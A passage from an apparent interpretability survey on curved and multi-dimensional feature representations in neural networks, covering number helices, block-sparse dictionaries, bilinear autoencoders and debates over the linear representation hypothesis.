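The count curve also appears in models other than Haiku. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open models. In six of the seven models whose curves it examined, three principal components captured 94% to 98% of the variance of the average activations. Projecting these averages onto the span of selected sparse features preserved the curve well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but less well in GPT-2. The GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly. Pythia 410M predicted 64% correctly despite being smaller than the largest GPT-2, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

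T-Tech also measured how fast the curve turns in the first two components and found a full turn about every 155 characters in the three stronger models. This period may come from the data rather than the models, because the lines were 150 characters wide and PCA tends to fit slow waves to whatever range it receives. Repeating the analysis with 100-character lines would show whether the period changes with line width.

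A related mechanism helps a larger model count down to a target. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words, and found three attention heads that respond to how much of the sentence is left. When the model read random strings of equal length, the heads' keys and queries lay on two aligned curves, which again showed ringing. The same heads were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

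### Numbers on a helix

Numbers written in the text have a similar shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$x(a) \approx C\,B(a)^\top ,$$

$$B(a) = \Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100\,\Big],$$

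where $C$ is a fitted matrix. With one period, this would be an ordinary helix, which circles around while moving along a line. With four, it is a helix that turns at four speeds. They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations had peaks there, and 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10.

The period of 10 can identify the last digit, but it puts neighbouring digits only 36° apart. The period of 5 puts them 72° apart, and the period of 2 puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The shorter periods therefore separate neighbouring numbers more widely, as the ripples do for character counts.

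Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix by linear regression after reducing the activations to 100 principal components. To test the fit by patching, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted value for $a$, and measured how much this raised the logit of the answer for $a$. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J. The PCA, helix and polynomial fits have nine terms each.

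| Task | Whole activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Whether $a$ is odd | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole activation and did better than the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But the principal components did better on division, multiplication and the equation, which suggests that the model's number representations contain structure the helix leaves out.

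Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as small networks trained on modular addition do. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices using the standard identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, but they couldn't isolate that calculation.

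In later work on Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 fall into separate clusters, each computing the sum for one period. They could also steer the model's answers to questions about months by writing a different sum into the circles for these periods, but only after enlarging the circles tenfold. Other parts of the activation may therefore also carry the sum.

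The helix is one of several descriptions of how models represent numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that numbers lie on a logarithmic scale that is close enough to linear over short ranges for linear probes to work. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds Fourier peaks in every kind of model it examined, but finds that a linear classifier can read the remainder after division by the period only with some training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimizers. A peak at period 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model can easily read off the last digit.

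### Training a model towards the helix

If the helix is useful for addition, giving it to a model early should help the model learn. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, tested this in November 2026 by training small models from scratch on web text in which each sequence ended with an addition problem. For part of training, they added the loss

$$1 - \frac{\langle K_H, K_F\rangle}{\|K_H\|\,\|K_F\|} .$$

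Here $K_H$ is the table of dot products between the model's centred activations for the numbers 0 to 999, and $K_F$ is the same table for points on a helix. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The loss is zero when the activations have exactly the shape of the helix, in any orientation and at any scale.

In a model with 53 million parameters, the extra loss raised accuracy on unseen sums, averaged over the whole of training, from 18% to 70%. A model's average depends on how early it learns as well as how accurate it ends up. With four times as much text, all the models without the extra loss eventually reached 90%, and the averages were 69% without the loss and 85% with it. A shuffled helix, which gave each number another number's position, didn't help, so the benefit depended on giving each number the right position.

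A target with a separate circle for each digit worked almost as well as the helix (84.9% against 88.2%), so the benefit didn't depend on a helix in particular. These models receive each number up to 999 as a single token, so they have to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. When the models received numbers digit by digit instead, the helix added little. The experiment shows that an arrangement based on place value makes addition easier to learn, but not that ordinary models learn to add by forming a helix, or that they need one.

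Tests on partly trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open family of models, give more evidence about ordinary training. Replacing a number's helix coordinates with those of another number destroyed accuracy wherever the model could add, so the model reads numbers from that subspace. But moving its activations onto a perfect helix never improved accuracy. Hong and colleagues also fine-tuned these models with the helix loss, which improved addition only while the model was still learning it and reduced accuracy once it was already above about 80%. In a mixture of tasks, the loss also lowered multiplication accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points.

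Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used a similar loss for character counts in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a small set of added weights to move the layer 5 activations towards an ideal helix, without training on the model's output. The average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error more, to 4.6, but barely changed how well the activations fit the helix ($R^2$ rose from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 under the helix loss).

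Todd and colleagues then copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, and the error fell only to 12.9 at best. Copying a different low-dimensional subspace, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. Training towards the helix therefore helped mainly by changing activations outside it. So an irregular helix can't be the main cause of the original model's line-break errors, even though removing the three dimensions that contain its count curve makes those errors much worse.

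## Training dictionaries whose units are subspaces

Researchers can train a dictionary whose units are small blocks of decoder vectors that activate together, so that each unit is a subspace from the start. They then don't need to know the shape in advance, as they would when training a model towards a helix, or work out which features belong together, as they would when grouping sparse features.

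### Counting blocks instead of directions

In its ideal form, an SAE looks for the strengths that minimise

$$\tfrac12\Big\|x - \sum_i a_i u_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\,\#\{i : a_i \neq 0\},$$

where # counts the active sparse features. (Minimising a count is too hard in practice, so real SAEs penalise the summed strengths or keep only the strongest.) A block dictionary replaces each decoder vector with a matrix $U_g$ of $m$ columns, and each strength with a list $a_g$ of $m$ numbers:

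$$\tfrac12\Big\|x - \sum_g U_g a_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda\,\#\{g : a_g \neq 0\}.$$

Each active block adds a penalty of $\lambda$, whatever the values of its $m$ coefficients. If one block spans the plane of the weekday circle, every day has the same penalty, and adding decoder vectors around the circle doesn't reduce it. The coefficients can also be negative, so two vectors are enough to represent the whole circle.

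The encoder selects which blocks to activate by the length of each block's coordinate vector $a_g$. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating the block's vectors, and its coordinates to match, changes neither that length nor the reconstruction.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive this objective from a simple model of activations. Each block is on with probability $\pi$, and when it is on, its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable explanation of an activation uses

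$$\lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(R)\Big).$$

The ball's volume $\mathrm{vol}(R)$ grows as $R^m$, so for large $R$ a bigger block must improve reconstruction enough to offset the penalty for its extra dimensions. Most block dictionaries instead fix the number of active blocks, which puts no penalty on block size. Reconstruction always improves with block size, so researchers need another reason to prefer a particular size.

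### How many subspaces fit

One reason to expect small blocks is that large subspaces may be harder to pack. In $d$ dimensions, one can fit about $e^{Cd\delta^2}$ unit vectors whose dot products with one another all stay below $\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. Engels and colleagues extended this to subspaces of dimension $m$, with $\delta$ now limiting the dot product of any unit vector from one subspace with any from another. They proved that one can fit at least

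$$\frac1m\, e^{C_1 d\,\delta^2/m^2}$$

subspaces, and at most

$$e^{C_2 (d-m)\,\delta^2 \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

(The theorem as printed has a different exponent in the upper bound. This is the one that the proof reaches.)

The lower bound comes from grouping nearly perpendicular vectors into bundles of $m$. If single vectors overlap by at most $\varepsilon$, vectors from two bundles can overlap by up to $m\varepsilon/(1-m\varepsilon)$, because the small overlaps add up. So the overlap between single vectors must be about $m$ times smaller, which puts $m^2$ in the exponent. The upper bound holds because each subspace contains many nearly perpendicular vectors, and the total across all subspaces can't exceed the number that fit in the whole space.

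If the two bounds each allowed a million features in 768 dimensions when $m = 1$, then for planes ($m = 2$) the lower bound would drop to 16 and the upper bound only to about 982,000. Engels and colleagues conclude that if the lower bound is close to the truth, models benefit greatly from giving each feature as few dimensions as possible. They add that the bounds assume every feature has $m$ dimensions, while many may have only one.

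The lower bound is probably far too pessimistic for small blocks. In this example, 384 planes fit with no overlap. Random subspaces also overlap very little. In 4,096 dimensions, two random three-dimensional subspaces rarely contain unit vectors with a dot product much above 0.05. So there is some pressure towards small blocks, but these bounds don't show that it is strong.

### Block-sparse featurizers in vision models

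Fel and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, built three versions of what they call a block-sparse featurizer:

- The vanilla version has a separate linear encoder and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate lists.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest, but makes the vectors within each block perpendicular and reuses the decoder as the encoder.
- The group lasso version shortens every block by a learned threshold, drops those that reach zero, and penalises the summed lengths.

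They first tested these on artificial data made by adding together four shapes at a time from a set of 128 known shapes, half of them line segments and half curved. For each shape, they found the block whose firing best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.53, even though it was allowed to use as many of its best-fitting sparse features as the shape had linear dimensions.

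That gap is partly due to how the test scores an SAE that spreads a shape over many features. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) took an SAE with the same number of parameters and grouped its features after training. On similar data, grouping raised its score from 0.36 to as much as 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the Grassmannian version. When some shapes tended to occur together, the best grouping method's score fell to 0.59, probably because it merged those shapes, while the blocks still scored 0.77.

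For real activations, Fel and colleagues used DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. They chose the block size by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy:

$$\log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(\text{coordinates}) + L(\text{error}) + \tfrac1N L(\text{dictionary}).$$

The first term specifies which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, and the last spreads the dictionary's description length over $N$ tokens. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance because performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped at that level. Bigger blocks leave less error to transmit but need more coordinates. In the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried.

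The baseline makes this result less convincing. With one-dimensional blocks, the Grassmannian version is an SAE that has to reuse its decoder as its encoder, a restriction ordinary SAEs don't have. The vanilla version doesn't have it either, and its best block size was between one and three. Fel and colleagues also describe the minima as shallow and trust only the general direction of the effect.

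Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, then examined how many of each block's dimensions the activations use. Their main measure was the stable rank, which is the total variance of the block's coordinates divided by the largest variance in any direction. It averaged about 3, even for blocks of 16 dimensions. They find this unsurprising because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

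But the stable rank is low whenever one direction dominates. A block with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.13 in each of the other fifteen has a stable rank of 2.95, although it uses all 16 dimensions. A second measure, the effective rank, gives more weight to the smaller directions and would be about 11 for this block. On DINOv3, the effective rank was around 10 for 16-dimensional blocks in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. The claim that visual concepts are about three-dimensional therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

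### Subspace-aware SAEs in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that their method would suit language less well than images. Dalili and Mahdavi had already trained a similar dictionary on language models, which they call a subspace-aware SAE. It keeps the $s$ blocks with the longest coordinate lists and minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_x \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|U_g E_g\|_* ,$$

where $E_g$ is the block's encoder and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The penalty shrinks directions that contribute little, so the chosen block size acts as a maximum. In artificial data, it reduced the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still well above 1, and left blocks for eight-dimensional features almost unchanged.

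The dictionary for layer 7 of GPT-2 small had 4,096 blocks of six vectors, with 20 blocks active per token. The baselines were three kinds of ordinary SAE, each of which also had 24,576 decoder vectors and 120 active numbers per token, and was trained on the same 300 million tokens. The table compares the blocks with the best baseline on each measure.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
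|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Concept-family absorption (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting when a unit fires from a description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

In the first row, replacing the activation with zeros would score 0% and leaving it unchanged would score 100%, so the blocks fall short of 100% by about four times as much as the best SAE. Absorption happens when the units that normally represent a feature don't fully respond to an input and other units represent the feature instead. The first-letter test checks for absorption in features such as "starts with S", and the family test checks for it in ten families such as weekdays, colours and countries.

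The blocks' advantage on first letters depends on the settings. With 60 active numbers instead of 120, one of the baselines had slightly less absorption than the blocks (9.1% against 10.7%). The advantage on families held at every sparsity for this dictionary size, but that test scores a whole block as one unit, so a block that covers all seven weekdays leaves fewer weekday units outside it that could absorb.

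To test whether a unit identifies which member of a family is present, Dalili and Mahdavi picked the one block, or up to six sparse features, that best detected the family as a whole. They then trained a classifier to predict the member from the unit's coordinates. Sparse features that detect weekdays in general may carry little information about which day it is, whereas choosing a block also gives the classifier the block's other coordinates. With 24 decoder vectors instead of six, the gap narrowed to 94.8% for blocks against 86.7% for sparse features.

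The dictionary for Mistral 7B had blocks of eight vectors, with ten blocks active at a time. The averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, inside a single block. On prompts that repeat a sentence containing a month name, removing the activation's component in the block that best detected months reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, though not that it uses the ring.

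### Units that measure squares

Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, adapted to this purpose, use quadratic units instead. Each basic unit multiplies two dot products,

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x),$$

where $l_j$ and $r_j$ are learned vectors. The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products of pairs of coordinates of $x$, rather than $x$ itself. Adding units together gives other quadratic functions. For example, if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $(w_1\cdot x)^2 + (w_2\cdot x)^2$ is the squared length of $x$ in the plane they span. For the weekday plane, this measures how strongly any day is present, much like the length of a block's coordinates. To see which day it is, one still has to project the activation onto the plane.

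One can read the relevant directions from the unit's weights without running text through the model. Dooms and Gauderis used this approach to find an off-centre circle for the first digits of years in a language model. But the products are the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the method can't distinguish opposite activations, and its errors aren't directly comparable with an SAE's.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) later reported that units combining several squares lowered the reconstruction error in language models. Autoencoders with different built-in assumptions learned different units but recovered the same subspace overall. How a dictionary divides that subspace therefore seems to depend more on its design than on the model.

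### Reconstruction as a test of the subspace hypothesis

If a model stores concepts in small subspaces, a block dictionary should describe its activations efficiently. The obvious test is to compare a block dictionary with an ordinary SAE that has the same number of parameters and active coefficients. If the block dictionary reconstructs activations better, that would support the subspace hypothesis.

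A loss for the block dictionary is much weaker evidence than a win, because this comparison favours the SAE. Choosing 20 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, while choosing 120 sparse features out of 24,576 takes about 1,089. If feature strengths can be negative, the SAE can produce any reconstruction the blocks can. A perfectly trained SAE with an ideal encoder would then never do worse, even if every feature in the model filled a six-dimensional subspace.

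Blocks can outperform SAEs only where SAEs fall short of this ideal, which sometimes happens. Dalili and Mahdavi made artificial activations from known subspaces and allowed 32 active numbers. For 16-dimensional features, the SAE explained 47% of the variance and blocks of eight explained 83%. For one-dimensional features, the SAE did better, explaining 99.6% compared with 91.6% for the blocks.

Block dictionaries showed no such advantage on GPT-2. With 12,288 decoder vectors and 120 active numbers, ordinary SAEs preserved 99.5% to 99.6% of next-token prediction. Blocks of two preserved 99.0%, blocks of four 98.8%, blocks of six 98.5% and blocks of eight 98.4%. Some decline would be expected whether or not GPT-2 has multi-dimensional features. Training both kinds of dictionary on artificial activations built only from separate directions would show how much. If blocks lost more there than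 on GPT-2, that would support the subspace hypothesis. The training also differed slightly, in that only the block dictionary had normalised inputs and a gradual warm-up in the main comparison.

Matching active units instead of active numbers has the opposite bias, because each block of three supplies three numbers for every one from an SAE unit. With active units matched, Fel and colleagues found that single blocks detected image classes better than single SAE units. Description length is a fairer measure because it counts the bits needed to specify every coordinate and which units are active, though it still depends on the allowed error and the baseline.

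A method with built-in blocks will also produce blocks, whatever the model contains. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated line segments sharing one three-dimensional block. Three such segments with equal variance would give a stable rank of 3, so a high stable rank doesn't show that a block holds one multi-dimensional feature. They also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, so that each feature could be matched to a block of the right size during training. The larger blocks dominated because they had more coordinates, and after a correction for size, the smallest blocks dominated instead.

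### What is inside a block

A block may contain several concepts, or only part of one. One block in the GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. The separability and mixture indices are as useful for blocks as for groups of sparse features. Conversely, Jerpelea and Ananthram often found one artificial shape split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. In two vision models, most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. Blocks therefore still need some grouping after training.

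A block that holds exactly one concept still gives only a subspace. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the activations may occupy a curve, a surface or some other part of that subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi likewise say that learning a subspace doesn't supply meaningful coordinates inside it, and that they often rely on inspecting blocks by hand.

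For image-model neurons that respond to curves at different orientations, Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that stays active at every orientation. Finding the block didn't reveal the shape of the representation in it, so they fed the model artificial curves turned through 360° and split the block's output into waves. The wave that completes one cycle per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, the one with two cycles for 18% and the one with three for 12%. The representation is therefore a closed curve that bends through at least six dimensions, though a plot of its first plane would have shown only a circle. When they passed a plain circle with added noise through the same block, the two faster waves accounted for only 0.04% of the variance each, so the block didn't create them.

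A block fires only if the norm of its coordinate vector is among the largest, so selecting tokens on which it fires can remove points near the center and make a filled disc look like a ring. The same can happen with ordinary sparse features.

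## Whether a curved feature counts as non-linear

Engels and colleagues released their paper on weekday circles in May 2024 as "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", and later changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear". In a footnote, they explain that the first version started a discussion about the difference between multi-dimensional and non-linear features. They now call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace isn't a line.

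The narrower claim also needs care, because a sum of single directions can describe a circle. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the point at angle $\theta$ is $\cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, v_2$. For this reason, Engels and colleagues call their hypothesis a stricter version of the old one. But neither coordinate means much alone. In the idealised week, for example, the first coordinate is highest on Monday and has the same value on Tuesday and Sunday. The circle is therefore evidence against the idea that every direction in the sum is a meaningful feature by itself, but not against describing the activations as a sum of directions.

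### Addition and scaling

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah proposed a definition of linearity that doesn't mention dimensions. A representation has to meet two conditions:

- Composition as addition: if one feature contributes the vector $a$ and another contributes $b$, a text with both features has the activation $a + b$, plus any constant bias.
- Intensity as scaling: if a feature contributes $a$ at strength 1, it contributes $\lambda a$ at strength $\lambda$.

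A weekday cone can meet both requirements. The contribution of a day can be written as $r\,(h, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $\theta$ gives the day, $r$ the strength, and the constant $h$ the height of the cone. Multiplying this vector by $\lambda$ changes $r$ to $\lambda r$ but leaves $\theta$ alone, so a weaker Monday still represents Monday. The cone can be added to other features as long as their subspaces are nearly perpendicular to it, a condition Olah notes is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Any change of meaning has to be a movement perpendicular to the ray from the origin, and moving around the circle satisfies this.

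The cones that Engels and colleagues saw are weak evidence that a real model meets the conditions, because the SAE's non-negative strengths produce cones anyway. Their sweep over angles and radii in Mistral 7B is better evidence for intensity as scaling, because they concluded from it that the angle encodes the day.

Composition as addition is harder to test, because the result depends on what counts as a feature. In Mistral, "very early" shifts each day towards the day before, so the direction of the shift differs between days. This violates addition if "very early" is a separate feature, but not if the time of the week is a single feature and phrases such as "very early on Monday" are further points on its circle. Merging two features into a larger one can often make addition hold in this way. However, merging every feature would leave a single one with thousands of dimensions, which would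 satisfy addition trivially and explain nothing. The condition is therefore useful only alongside a requirement that features be small and irreducible.

Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function should recover a feature's strength with little noise, but wasn't sure that it belongs in the definition. A flat circle around the origin doesn't meet this condition, because any linear function that gives 1 at some point of the circle gives −1 at the opposite point, so it can't recover the strength of "some weekday". The cone meets it because its first coordinate is $rh$ for every day. This would be a practical reason for a model to have the extra dimension.

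### Shapes that would fail

If intensity scales a feature's vector, a ray from the origin can meet the full-strength shape only once. Otherwise, a weakened version of one value would be the same vector as another value at full strength.

A flat spiral breaks this rule. Suppose a model placed the numbers on a spiral that turns once every ten steps, so that 1, 11 and 21 lie in the same direction at growing distances. Shrinking the vector for 21 would then turn it into the vector for 11. Some rays from the origin also cross a circle twice if the circle doesn't surround the origin, but Olah allows a constant bias to move the zero point, which can put the origin inside the circle. The number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark follows the rule without any shift, because two points on the same ray would need circular parts of different sizes, and the helix's circles have a fixed radius.

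Addition fails when one feature changes what another contributes. If putting a sentence in the past tense reversed the weekday vector, tense would have no fixed vector of its own. Researchers once suspected something similar in a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for black against white discs were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. If we write a disc's colour, whose disc it is and whose turn it is as +1 or −1, the colour is the product of the other two, and a linear probe cannot compute a product. The model was representing the board linearly, but researchers had first probed for a disc's colour instead of whose disc it was.

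Much of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from probes like these or from adding a vector to change what a model does. Olah points out that this evidence supports linearity in the sense of the two conditions, but doesn't show that features are one-dimensional. Each point on a circle has its own ray with a fixed meaning, so a probe for "Monday" finds a direction whether Monday is a separate feature or one of infinitely many points on the circle.

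### Strong and weak forms

The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues uses a different distinction, taken from Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. The strong form of the hypothesis is that directions represent all the features a network uses, and the weak form is that they represent some of them. One counterexample refutes the strong form, and the survey lists several. The last column of this table, added here, gives the verdict under Olah's conditions.

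| Representation | Model | What it represents | Can the shape meet Olah's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric layers ("onion") | GRU, a recurrent network | Token position | No |
| Circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | Days, months | Yes |
| Spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Numbers in addition | Yes, if it is a helix |
| Spiral | Llama 3 70B | The periodic table | Depends on the spiral |
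| "Centroid affinity" | DINOv2, GPT-2 Large | Handwritten digits, the token "an" | Unclear |
| None found | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | Relations that rarely occur together in text, such as company and CEO | Unclear |

Most of the entries from language models refute only the claim that features are one-dimensional. The last row records only that researchers looked for a linear map and didn't find one, so it isn't evidence for any particular non-linear shape.

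The weak form, by contrast, can't be refuted. It claims only that some features are linearly represented, so any failed case can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose to test one feature at a time, with the model, the place in the network and the set of texts also fixed. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear map $Wx + b$ predicts it with an average loss below a tolerance chosen in advance. The claim that the model uses the representation is separate, and testing it requires an intervention.

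Applied to the idealised week, this definition gives a verdict that depends on how we specify the feature.

| What the linear map should report | Seven days on a circle | Seven perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Which day it is (highest of seven scores) | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it is the weekend | Yes | Yes |
| The day's number, from 0 to 6 | No | Yes |
| Whether it is Monday, Wednesday or Friday | No | Yes |

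On the circle, the best linear prediction of the day's number explains 66% of the variance and has a typical error of 1.2 days, because Sunday, with the highest number, is next to Monday, with the lowest. A straight line can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days because it can only cut off days that are next to one another. The survey lists the circle as a counterexample to the strong form, but under the survey's own definition "which day is it?" has a linear representation. Curvature does make the questions in the last two rows harder to answer. A model with seven separate directions could answer either one with a single dot product, while a model with a flat circle needs at least one non-linear step.

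Theory doesn't settle how common linear representations should be. The proofs that training favours them apply only to the last layer, just before the model computes its logits. Most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Which properties survive a change of coordinates

Multiplying the activations at some point in a network by an invertible matrix leaves the outputs unchanged if the next step undoes the multiplication. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that anyone making a claim about representations should state which changes of this kind leave it true. "Group action" is the mathematical term for a consistent set of such changes. Under their proposal, the hypothesis becomes a family of claims, each with a different standard for when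 two representations count as the same.

Any invertible matrix maps lines to lines and planes to planes. On this account, a one-dimensional feature is a line, a $k$-dimensional feature is a $k$-dimensional subspace, and both are equally linear. Olah's two conditions also still hold after the mapping, because a matrix preserves sums and scalar multiples.

Stretching the idealised weekday circle threefold along the Monday axis turns it into an ellipse. The days still lie in a plane, in calendar order, each on its own ray. But the cosine similarity of Monday and Tuesday rises from 0.62 to 0.92, while the similarity of Tuesday and Wednesday falls to −0.20. Grouping by direction with a threshold of 0.5 would now put Sunday, Monday and Tuesday in one group and the other four days in another. Angles, cosine similarities, variance shares and estimates of intrinsic dimension stay the same only under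 rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling. Distances and an SAE's reconstruction error change even under uniform rescaling.

How much the choice of coordinates matters depends on the part of the network. Mackey and colleagues argue that ordinary lengths and angles have a special status in the main activations, because the model adds vectors there and then normalises them by length. Inside an attention head, one can multiply every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the matching inverse without changing any dot product between them, and so without changing the model. A common way of encoding position, by rotating queries and keys, reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. For the line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the finding that the dot product peaks near the end of a line therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, but the exact shape of the two curves in the head's own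 space partly does.

Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. They accept this, but reply that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the geometry recurs across training runs.

### A test from tangent spaces

Mackey and colleagues use tangent-space projection to separate straight features from curved ones. The projection also tests the strong form, which predicts that every activation lies in its own tangent space.

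The test roughly checks whether a feature's representation scales with its intensity, but this doesn't quite match Olah's definition. For example, a weekday circle that always appears at full strength fails the test, but Olah's definition could count it as linear. Mackey and colleagues use "weak linear representation hypothesis" for a sum of rays and curved shapes, while Smith used "weak" in a different sense.

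They also trained an SAE with 28 sparse features on their small network that adds numbers and copies a list. Of these, 22 covered the two number circles, which together occupy four dimensions, leaving only six for the eight straight features. Michaud and colleagues had warned that curved features could take up most of a dictionary in this way.

They then split the activations of three language models into a tangent part and a remainder. To see what each part contains, they used the J-lens, a linear map that estimates which tokens an activation makes more likely later on. In Qwen 2.5 7B, keeping only the tangent part improved the readings on five of six tests and left the sixth unchanged. In OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, it helped on tests of translation, typing errors and word association, but not on arithmetic. There, keeping only the remainder improved the readings in OLMo, and keeping either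 part alone made them worse in Llama.

These results are consistent with most features being straight and number features being curved. But the J-lens is a single linear map, so it probably detects straight features more easily than curved ones. The tangent directions are also approximate.

### The case for one-dimensional units

Peng and colleagues defended one-dimensional features in October 2026 with what they call an atomic theory. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$, with non-negative strengths, and that the directions are different enough for the strengths to be recoverable. If every combination of $K$ features also occurs in some text, the list is essentially unique. Any shorter list that describes the activations exactly needs at least $2K$ directions for some texts.

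That is a statement about perfect dictionaries. For SAEs that are too small to hold all $M$ features, they prove that a good SAE of size $m$ recovers feature $i$, at least approximately, whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of texts in which the feature is active, the features are in order of frequency, and $C$ is a constant. A common feature should therefore appear in a small SAE and stay in every larger one.

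Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 sparse features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) of the decoder vectors had a match in every larger SAE. A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, whereas the similarity between two random directions in Gemini's 3,072 dimensions is typically about 0.02. When they compared firing patterns instead, 59.7% and 66.4% persisted. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal components shared a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

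The theory also gives a different account of why features split as dictionaries grow. In the Gemini SAE with 512 features, a feature for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of those beginning with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 features, the corresponding feature fired on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature fired instead. With 131,072 features, the "a" feature again fired on 95% of them, alongside the "ab" feature. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more features at once. So this kind of splitting comes from too tight a limit on active features, and can happen without a continuous structure for the SAE to divide more finely.

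Peng and colleagues see no conflict between atomic features and curved shapes. They rebuilt the month and colour shapes from feature strengths alone, and they take this as a sign that correlated one-dimensional features together look like a curve.

This last argument is the weakest part of the case. As Bhalla and colleagues had already pointed out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry in some form. We can therefore expect to find the curve among the SAE's features whether or not those features exist in the model.

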